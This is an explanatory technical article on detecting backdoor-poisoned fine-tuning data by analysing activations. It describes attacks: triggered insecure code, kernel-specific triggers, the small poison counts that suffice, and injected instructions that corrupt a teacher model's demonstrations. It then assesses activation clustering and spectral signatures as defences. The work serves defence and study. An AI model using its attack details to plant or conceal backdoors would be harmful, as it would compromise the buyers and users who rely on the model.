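# Finding hidden triggers in fine-tuning data from outside suppliers by examining model activations

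## How a supplier's data can plant a triggered behaviour

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a date. One way to plant a backdoor is to slip examples of it into data that somebody else will use to train a model. Companies that adapt language models to their own purposes often buy such data from outside contractors or platforms (suppliers, from here on), and few read all of it. Since 2018, researchers have tried to find the planted examples by examining the numbers that the trained model's layers compute when it processes them.

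Microsoft describes a backdoored model as one that has learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. Ordinary malware is a program hidden in a file, where a scanner can look for it, but a learned instruction is spread over the same weights the model uses for its normal tasks.

### Fine-tuning on bought examples

A language model comes out of pretraining, on a vast quantity of mostly public text, able to continue almost any passage but with no particular trade. Supervised fine-tuning gives it one. The data are pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the response that a good assistant would give. For each pair the model assigns a probability to every successive token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T, training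 lowers the loss

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's weights. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a pair that teaches good practice from one that teaches bad practice. Whatever response the supplier wrote is, for the purposes of training, the right one.

Good pairs are expensive to make. A set for a coding assistant needs programmers to write or at least check the answers, and most companies have none to spare. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the options for training agents, which are models that act through tools and web pages. A developer can take demonstrations from third-party vendors and public repositories, or collect them with human annotators or a stronger "teacher" model. Fine-tuning sets are small compared with pretraining corpora, so a modest number of bad examples can affect the model. *On The Dangers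 of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a limited dataset could seem to improve a model while giving it a significant bias.

Suppose a company buys 30,000 pairs for its coding assistant. In 29,700 of them, a user asks for a function or a bug fix and gets a sound answer. In the other 300, the request includes the words "for the quarterly build", and the answer contains a database query that an outsider could hijack. Those 300 are the poisoned examples, the rest are clean examples, and the poison rate is 1%. A reviewer who opens 100 pairs at random has a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned pair. A single poisoned pair looks like a careless programmer's mistake, because the link between the phrase and the flaw is visible only across many pairs. After training, the assistant writes safe code unless the user mentions the quarterly build.

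The example is invented, but it resembles real attacks. Toulas, in *Trojan Puzzle attack trains AI assistants into suggesting malicious code*, reported on an attack against code-suggestion models that evaded static detection and signature-based cleaning of the dataset. The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models trained to repair security flaws correctly in any project, but also to add one harmless line that prints "Hacked" when the code comes from the Linux kernel. The models recognise kernel code by its file paths and coding style, so a buyer has no secret word to search for. The training used other C projects and other operating-system kernels as counterexamples, which kept the trigger specific to Linux.

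### Why normal evaluation misses it

A buyer usually tests a fine-tuned model on held-out prompts and public benchmarks, which contain the trigger only by chance. If "for the quarterly build" occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary requests, a test of 5,000 requests has about a 5% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, one insecure answer in 5,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

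Benchmark scores can even lead a buyer to choose a poisoned model over a clean one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The resulting model refused every harmful request in their test when the trigger was absent and complied with 96% of them when it was present. It scored 75% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored 50%. The original model scored 95%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to trouble with the multiple-choice format, and each score is based on only 100 questions.

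Inspecting the weights does not reveal the attack either. Banerjee, writing on AI integrity for a compute-policy newsletter, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs and leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the model. Examining activations is a way to look for less obvious ones.

### The threat model

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants and what the defender has to work with. Here the supplier can write anything in the prompts and responses of the training examples, but does not run the training, choose its settings or alter the weights. The buyer has the full dataset, the base model and the fine-tuned weights, but does not know whether the dataset contains poisoned examples or, if it does, what the trigger and the behaviour are.

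Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a policy, a rule π that takes the model from what it observes, o, to what it does:

π(o) = π†(o) if the trigger t is in o, and π*(o) otherwise.

Here π* is the behaviour the buyer paid for and π† is the attacker's. The second half of the definition matters as much as the first, because people would soon notice a backdoor that spoiled ordinary behaviour. In their account, the attacker needs to know only the format in which the agent receives observations and issues actions, and needs no access to weights, gradients or random seeds. A real supplier already knows this format because the buyer's order specifies it.

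Souly and colleagues point out that the buyer has one advantage: the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first, and the buyer can then take its time inspecting both the dataset and the trained model.

Poisoned pairs can enter a delivery in three ways. A malicious supplier controls every pair, so it can scatter the poisoned ones across topics and write clean ones that resemble them. A single compromised worker at an honest supplier has less control. If that worker writes 500 of the 30,000 pairs, the poison rate cannot exceed 1.7%, and the supplier's records may show that all the suspect pairs have one author. Contamination can also come from upstream, without anyone at the supplier intending harm. Boisvert and colleagues built such a case by hiding instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that a teacher model used while it recorded demonstrations. The teacher followed these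 instructions, and its bad actions went into the training data, with 200 poisoned demonstrations among 4,000 in a customer-service benchmark and 1,242 among 54,000 in a web-browsing one.

How often this happens in commerce is unclear. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the external contractors who gather fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this in practice is less well studied than the poisoning of public web pages.

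A base model may also arrive with a backdoor already in it. Training on good data does not reliably remove it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports tests in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Screening the supplier's data cannot find such a backdoor, because the examples that planted it are not in that data. Such a backdoor also undermines any method that compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model that the buyer believes to be clean.

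### How few examples suffice

Before 2025, researchers mostly described poisoning as a percentage of the data, which made large datasets look safer. Souly and colleagues tested whether that percentage determines the risk in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the two sets of results need separate treatment.

To test pretraining, the researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They used three random seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is, and took a rise of 50 as the threshold for visible breakdown. The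 attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues did not establish that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages of training, and in their own smaller tests it mostly did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports backdoors that did survive. Zhang poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, carried out the attacker's command about 92% of the time.

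The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a buyer's situation. In the main one, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training sets combined harmless instruction pairs, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, always with equal numbers of the last two. The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. It depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

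They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, where they also planted a simpler behaviour, a switch from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in each case. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset. In the curves the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, the required number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. This value rises from about 1.9 to 2.4 as n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They warn that the exact form of the curves is sensitive to how they searched for them, so the slow growth is more reliable than the formula.

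The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the buyer's training settings. On 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The backdoor also faded when a long run of clean examples followed the poisoned ones, and it was almost gone after 100,000. Targeted retraining worked much faster, with about 100 German questions with English answers bringing the German backdoor's success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew to train against German, and a buyer would not.

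These counts are only an order-of-magnitude guide for a real delivery. The models are now old and the behaviours are simple. The trigger was a fixed string of three Latin-looking words, which a buyer might well notice and a competent attacker would avoid. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviours need more examples, but other work suggests that the numbers stay small even so. Help Net Security describes an attack that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, written in text ordinary enough to contain nothing that content filters would catch. Boisvert and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential user information in more than 80% of tasks, while the agents kept doing their normal work.

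### When the model can run commands

A backdoored coding agent can do harm directly, whereas a backdoored chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of attacks through the post-training supply chain, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can, they warn, lead to remote code execution, where the attacker's commands run on the machine the agent is working on, with whatever access the agent has there.

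Microsoft writes in its summary of the article that such data "can trigger" these outcomes. This establishes a threat, and Zhang's experiment shows that the consequence is achievable, at least through pretraining. But the summary names no victim or incident, so it does not establish that anyone has done this to a real buyer. On the same day, Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft Research had shown how small tweaks to a model's weights could create a backdoor, and that the company said nobody had yet spotted the technique in real-world use.

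### What a screen measures

To find the 300 poisoned pairs among the 30,000, a buyer needs a quantity that differs between them and the rest. Two candidates come from inside the model. One is the activation, the vector of numbers that a network layer produces for an input, also called a hidden state or representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for each token. If the model has learned to treat "for the quarterly build" as a signal, the activations of the poisoned pairs may share a feature that those of the clean pairs lack.

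A per-example gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that reduces the loss on a single training example fastest, written −∇_θ ℓ(θ; x, y) in the notation above. It has one number for every weight, about eight billion for the same model, so nobody works with it uncompressed on a large dataset.

A screen flags some examples, whatever quantity it uses. Suppose it flags 240 of the 300 poisoned pairs and 594 of the 29,700 clean ones, 834 in all.

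| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (papers call it recall) | Share of poisoned examples that the screen flags | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of clean examples that the screen flags | 594 / 29,700 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that really are poisoned | 240 / 834 = 29% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 0.42 |

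Precision is low despite the low false alarm rate because clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1. Even with its high detection rate, the screen misses 60 poisoned pairs, which is within the range of 50 to 90 at which the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% success. A buyer who deleted all 834 flagged pairs and trained on the rest might still get a model with a working backdoor.

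## Activation clustering: splitting each class into two groups

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to find poisoned examples without using any data known to be clean. Earlier defences needed so much clean data that a buyer who had it would have little need for a supplier. One needed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits.

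Activation clustering works on classifiers, models that put each input into one of a fixed set of classes. To plant a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker takes examples from one class (the source class), adds the trigger and relabels them as another class (the target class). In one of the paper's tests, the source class is stop signs, the target class is speed-limit signs and the trigger is a sticky note on the sign.

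The trained network gives the speed-limit label to both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a note, but for different internal reasons. It uses features that speed-limit signs share to label the genuine sign, and stop-sign features combined with the note to label the other. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should show up in the activations. Training keeps the activations of stop signs and speed-limit signs apart because the network still has to distinguish them when there is no note, but nothing in training pushes one kind of speed-limit sign away from another.

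### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the whole untrusted dataset, poison included.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Within each class, reduce each activation vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary as independently of each other as possible.
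5. Split the class into two groups with the k-means algorithm, setting k, the number of groups, to 2.
6. Decide whether one of the two groups is poison.

The paper's text describes step 3 as sorting examples by their labels in the training data, but its pseudocode sorts them by the class the network predicts. The two groupings are nearly the same once the network has learned the backdoor, because the network then gives poisoned examples the attacker's label.

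Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because this improved detection on handwritten digits. They reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions because distances become less informative in very high dimensions, where near and far points look about equally far away. Six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results. ICA did better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

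K-means starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

Σ_{x in G₁} ‖x − μ₁‖² + Σ_{x in G₂} ‖x − μ₂‖²,

where G₁ and G₂ are the groups and μ₁ and μ₂ their centres. The researchers also tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

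### Three rules for deciding whether a group is poison

K-means splits any class into two groups, whether or not the class is poisoned, so the split alone is not evidence of poisoning. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to judge whether a given split indicates poisoned data.

**Retraining** tests a group by training a new network on everything else and using it to classify the examples that were left out. Let l be the number of these examples that the network assigns to their dataset label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The group counts as clean if l/p is above 1 and as poison if it is below 1. A network trained without any stop signs with notes on them will usually still classify one as a stop sign. If it classified a group of 500 supposed speed-limit signs as 20 speed-limit signs and 460 stop signs, l/p would be 20/460, or 0.04, and the buyer would also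 learn which class the poison came from.

This rule takes a lot of compute. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) point out that it requires training two new networks for every class, and that it works only if the poison has collected in one group. If a few dozen poisoned examples remain in the training data, the new network may learn the backdoor from them. If it does, it will give the excluded poison the attacker's label, and the l/p score will make the poisoned group look clean. This is a realistic worry because small numbers of poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

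The buyer can compare the **relative size** of the two groups. If 15% of a class is poison, one group should hold about 15% of its examples. A clean class has no such division, and *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) explains that k-means tends to split a single, evenly spread cluster in half. The buyer picks the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and suspects any group smaller than that.

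**Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two groups describe the data. For example i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b(i) its average distance to the members of the other group. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the score for the class is the average of s(i) over all its examples. It runs from −1 to 1. An example at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 8 from the other scores 0.75. With distances of 5 and 5.5 it scores 0.09, which is what one would expect if the boundary ran through a continuous cloud. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the score with that of trusted clean data. Where there is none, they recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller group counts as poison.

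### Digits, road signs and film reviews

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned image was labeled as the next digit up, with 9 labeled as 0. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean, with an F1 score of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8% and an accuracy of 58.6%, well below the 90% from calling every image clean. The separation at this poison rate therefore comes from what the network has learned. With 33% of the data poisoned, however, clustering the raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy.

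These figures measure the split, before any rule has decided whether poison is present. The same is true for the road signs, which came from LISA, a set of video frames filmed from a moving car. The split was perfect when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. At 10% or less, the researchers could not create a working backdoor, so they had nothing to detect.

The film reviews are the only text data in the paper. Chen and colleagues took positive reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "travelerthehorse" and labelled them negative. K-means split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479. They then summarised each group with a topic model, which picks out words that tend to occur together. The large group's topics included words such as "bad" and "dull". The small group's topics included "good" and "fun", and both of them contained the trigger. Anyone reading the small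 group would have found entries like "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse" labelled as negative.

A buyer could use this directly, because it turns a pattern in the activations into a few texts for a person to read. But the trigger was a nonsense word that appeared in every poisoned review and nowhere else, so counting words in the negative class would probably have exposed it too.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether k-means could still separate poisoned from clean examples when a class was naturally varied. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the split was 99.9% accurate. Accuracy was 100% for a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights and was poisoned with examples from two other classes.

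After finding the poisoned digits, the researchers relabelled them with their source class and continued training on them. This took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. In the version with 33% poison, error rates fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

### Clean classes that look poisoned

The paper reports each rule's measurements on ten classes, with and without poison. Poison made up 15% of each poisoned class, except for the warning signs (30%) and the reviews (9%).

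| Class | l/p score, clean / poisoned | Smaller group, clean / poisoned | Silhouette, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15.18 / 0.01 | 47% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Digit 1 | 8.92 / 0 | 42% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.33 |
| Digit 2 | 8.35 / 0.01 | 43% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.10 |
| Digit 3 | 6.49 / 0.01 | 44% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Digit 4 | 15.47 / 0 | 30% / 15% | 0.09 / 0.22 |
| Digit 5 | 9.40 / 0 | 37% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.16 |
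| Digits 7–9 merged | 23.74 / 0.01 | 30% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Speed-limit signs | 3.54 / 0.13 | 37% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 5.83 / 0 | 45% / 29% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 315.5 / 0.01 | 44% / 9% | 0.07 / 0.30 |

Retraining separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best automatic rule. The relative size of the two clusters is less reliable. The clean 4s and the clean merged class both split 30/70, while the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, so a cut-off that catches the warning signs is within one percentage point of also flagging clean digits.

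The silhouette score is even weaker. Three of the ten clean classes score above a threshold of 0.10, and three of the ten poisoned classes score below 0.15. The warning-sign class scores 0.09 whether clean or poisoned, even though k-means separated its poisoned examples perfectly.

The silhouette rule did worse in later tests on harder images. Xiang and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On clean data, the highest silhouette scores of any class were 0.52, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.24 for the four types, all far above 0.15. For the first type, they raised the threshold to 0.52 to remove the false alarms, but the rule then missed more than half of their 18 attacks.

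*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the recommended thresholds on a German road-sign dataset with 43 classes, using simple patches as triggers. At a threshold of 0.10, the rule flagged every poisoned class but also 59.5% of the clean ones. At 0.15, it flagged only 3.3% of the poisoned classes but 18.8% of the clean ones.

The scores also overlapped in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), where many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included images with a trigger. That result is less relevant to a buyer because nobody had planted these backdoors. The researchers had searched for patterns that happen to fool networks trained on clean data, so the networks had never trained on the trigger images.

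### When the split itself goes wrong

Xiang and colleagues also measured how well the two groups separated poisoned images from clean ones, assuming that the defender already knew which class was poisoned. Poisoned images made up roughly a tenth of that class, about the same share as in the digit test. With a wide network (one with many units per layer), the detection rate was between 79% and 99%, and in 14 of the 18 attacks fewer than 0.5% of the class's clean images landed in the wrong group. With a compact version of the same design, the detection rate was between 23% and 96%, and in 16 of the 18 attacks more than 20% of the clean images landed in the wrong group. The tests differed only in the defender's choice of network, and both networks classified ordinary images about equally well.

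They attribute the failures to natural variety within a class, which Chen and colleagues thought they had ruled out as a problem. When the poisoned activations lie close to the clean ones, the largest gap in the class may be between two kinds of clean image, and k-means splits the class there. The merged digits caused no trouble because the poisoned activations in that test lay far from those of all three digits. Xiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, as were Wang and colleagues, and they used PCA where the original used ICA, so their figures may somewhat understate how well activation clustering works.

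The accuracy of activation clustering also depends on the type of trigger. In a comparison of defences in *RPP* (2026), it detected 97.8% of poisoned examples with a false alarm rate of 2.8% when the trigger was a simple patch, but 23.1% with a false alarm rate of 10.6% when the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image.

### How much poison the method needs

The size rule works only while the poisoned share of the class stays below the chosen cut-off, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) note in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. That share can be much larger than the poison rate of the whole dataset. If a class makes up a fraction q of the data and the attacker moves a further fraction r into it, the poisoned share of the class is r/(q + r).

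Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran into this limit with a cut-off of 35%. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so when 1%, 5% and 10% of the dataset is poisoned, the poison makes up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. The detection rate was 92% at 1% poisoning and 96% at 5%. At 10% it was zero in all five training runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Tamang did not establish whether k-means had separated the poison correctly before the size rule discarded the result.

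The same tests included five runs on clean CIFAR-10. The method flagged nothing in three of them, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang does not explain why. The numbers would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other, which is no more uneven than the splits for clean digits in the original paper.

Too little poison causes a different problem, which a rough calculation makes visible. Suppose that a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, that the average poisoned activation lies at a distance Δ from the average clean one, and that the clean activations form a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation σ in its widest direction. Splitting n examples into poisoned and clean lowers the k-means total by nε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting the clean cloud through the middle lowers it by n(2/π)σ². The poison split wins only if

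Δ > σ √(0.64 / (ε(1 − ε))).

If a third of the class is poisoned, the poison has to lie 1.7 standard deviations away, compared with 2.7 at 10% and about 8 at 1%. The exact figures will differ for real classes, which are not bell-shaped, and because ICA rescales the directions, but the required distance still grows as the poison gets rarer.

Chen and colleagues tested poisoned shares between 9% and 33% of the target class, where this requirement is mild. Tamang tested a lower share on chest X-rays, poisoning 1% of the dataset, which made up just under 4% of the target class. The detection rate was still 99.6%, but the trigger was a solid square at maximum brightness, which looks very different from a normal X-ray.

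### What a buyer would need

Activation clustering needs a model that has already learned the backdoor. The buyer therefore has to train on the supplier's data before screening it, which is affordable for fine-tuning, and keep the resulting model out of use.

The method also needs class labels. A company that buys 20,000 customer messages marked "urgent" or "routine" could run it as published. If the classes were equal in size and a supplier had added 300 mislabelled messages to the routine class, the poison would make up about 3% of that class, a third of the lowest share in the original tests. The coding assistant's 30,000 pairs have no such labels, since every response is a different piece of text. If they were all treated as one class, the 300 poisoned pairs would make up 1% of it. The clean pairs already differ by programming language and task, so k-means would be more likely to split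 the class by those differences than to separate the poisoned pairs.

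## Spectral signatures: scoring examples along the direction of greatest variation

K-means assigns every example to one of two groups but does not rank examples by how suspicious they are. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives each example a score instead. Like Chen and colleagues, it starts from the observation that a trained network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training tends to strengthen the network's response to it. A group of examples that sits apart from the rest of its class adds variation to the class's activations along the direction that separates them, and singular value decomposition finds the direction of greatest variation. This added variation is the "spectral signature", named after the spectrum, the list of a matrix's singular values.

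### The algorithm in two dimensions

1. Train the network on the whole dataset and record the activation hᵢ of every training example at one of the later layers.
2. Take one class and subtract its average activation h̄ from each of its activations.
3. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which the squared projections of the examples have the largest sum.
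4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the 1.5b examples with the highest scores, where b is the buyer's upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
6. Do the same for every other class, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

The paper uses ε for both this bound and the poisoned share of a class. Here, b is the bound and ε is the share.

Suppose a network computed only two numbers per example, so we could plot a class on paper. The class has 900 clean examples in a cloud around the origin, with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. Another 100 examples are poisoned and form a cloud of the same shape 12 units higher.

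Centring moves the origin to the class average, 1.2 units above the middle of the clean cloud. Without this step, v could point from zero towards the class average, regardless of how the examples differ. The vertical variance is 1 plus a contribution of ε(1 − ε)Δ² from the gap Δ between the clouds. Here that contribution is 0.1 × 0.9 × 144 = 12.96, which brings the total to 13.96. This exceeds the horizontal variance of 9, so v is vertical. A typical clean example is 1.2 units below the average and scores 1.44, while a typical poisoned one is 10.8 units above it and scores about 117. Squaring is necessary because v could equally well point up or down. With b = 100, the algorithm removes all 100 poisoned examples and 50 clean ones, 150 in total.

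If the poisoned cloud is only 8 units up, the vertical variance falls to 1 + 0.09 × 64 = 6.76, which is less than the horizontal variance of 9, so v becomes horizontal. The scores then measure how far left or right an example lies, which doesn't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The algorithm removes about 15 poisoned examples and 135 clean ones, even though the poisoned cloud is eight vertical standard deviations above the clean one.

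### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved that a large enough gap rules out this failure. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned activations in every direction, let Δ be the distance between their means, and let ε be below one half. If

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cut-off on the score that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below. The proof first shows that a gap this large forces v to point mostly along it. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many members of any distribution can lie far from its mean.

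The required gap is about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24.5σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. Like the gap for k-means, it grows as 1/√ε.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the gap is smaller than the lemma requires. In the toy case σ is 3, so the lemma requires a gap of 23 units, but v already turns vertical at about 9.4. The required gap is larger than necessary because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible shape of cloud, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants.

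For finite datasets, they proved a version with 10 in place of 6. It also requires the number of examples to grow as d log n / ε, where d is the length of the activation vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so with 1% poison d/ε alone is about 410,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a delivery of 30,000 pairs, and only experiments can show whether the method works at that size.

### The first experiments

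Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. They added 250 or 500 images from another class to a target class of 5,000, giving each added image a small mark (a pixel, an X or an L) and the target class's label. They used activations from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. A buyer couldn't choose the layer this way without already knowing which examples were poisoned.

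The singular values showed this stretching. For clean cat images, the largest was 1,017 and the second largest was 892. With poisoned car images among the cats, the largest rose to 1,884, but the second largest rose only to 1,031.

In the 16 main runs, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images that carried the mark. One round of removal removed every poisoned image in nine runs and missed 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 8.3%, in a case where a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

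The method missed the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well. It left 57 poisoned examples in the run with the lowest attack success rate, 74%, and none in any run with a rate above 97%. Those 57 were too few to reinstall the backdoor in this network, though a similar number was enough in some of Souly and colleagues' tests on language models.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the signature. When they poisoned it with cars, the method caught all the poison in all eight runs. That is encouraging, but cars look very different from cats and dogs, so the gap between the cars and the pets was probably large compared with the variation among the pets.

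### False alarms by design

The algorithm removes the same number of examples from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. With b = 250, it discards 375 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 3,750 in all, to catch 250 poisoned ones. Even if it catches all 250, it also discards 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images, for a false alarm rate of 7% and a precision of 6.7%. On a clean dataset it would still discard 3,750 images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 15% on CIFAR-10 in a test where the method caught no poison. A bound of 10% of each class would produce that rate.

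This loss may be acceptable to a buyer who only wants a safe model, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 held steady. It matters more if the buyer wants to read the flagged examples or confront the supplier with them, because there would be 14 clean ones for every poisoned one. The algorithm removes fewer clean examples when there are fewer classes. If the coding assistant's 30,000 pairs formed a single class and the buyer correctly guessed b = 300, the algorithm would remove 450 pairs, of which at least 150 would be clean. But the buyer has no way to know b, and with a cautious guess of 3,000 the algorithm would remove 4,500 pairs.

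### Harder tests

The method did much worse on other attacks and datasets. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, changed a single pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. Spectral signatures caught 471 of the poisoned images when there were 500, 103 when there were 250, and none when there were 125. In the test with 125, the method removed only clean images, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% to 83%, though the rise may be chance, since the researchers retrained only once. In Wang and colleagues' tests for *PiDAn*, the method removed less than half of the poisoned images from an ImageNet dataset and less than 30% from a dataset of German road signs. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used poisoned images whose features barely differed from those of the target class. The method found none of the 100 poisoned images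 in eight of ten tests, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

The score also fails when too much of the class is poisoned. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned means are Δ apart, the clean mean lies εΔ from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)Δ from it. These distances are equal when half the class is poisoned, so the squared scores no longer separate the two groups.

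Tamang reached this point on CIFAR-10 and measured the result as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, where chance is 0.5. It was 0.934 when poison made up 9% of the target class, 0.811 at 33% and 0.545 at 50%. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its class before pooling the classes, so even a perfect ranking within the target class would have given only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The method came close to those ceilings at 9% and 33% and failed only at 50%.

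### SPECTRE: rescaling the clean variation first

Hayase and colleagues traced most of the failures on rare poison to the problem in the second toy case, where the poison differs from the clean examples in a direction in which they vary little, so v instead follows a direction in which they vary a lot. They fix this by whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. In the toy case, this means dividing the horizontal coordinate by 3. The horizontal variance becomes 1 while the vertical variance stays at 6.76, so v becomes vertical, which is the direction in which the poison differs.

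The buyer doesn't know the clean cloud's variances, and ordinary whitening uses those of the whole class, poison included. The vertical variance of the whole class is 6.76, so whitening divides the vertical coordinate by its square root, 2.6. Both variances are then exactly 1, and the poison no longer stretches the cloud in any direction. The poisoned cloud's height above the class average shrinks from 7.2 to 2.8. That would still be visible in two dimensions, but in 50 dimensions the squared lengths of clean activations vary by about 10 either way by chance, more than the 7.7 that a height of 2.8 adds.

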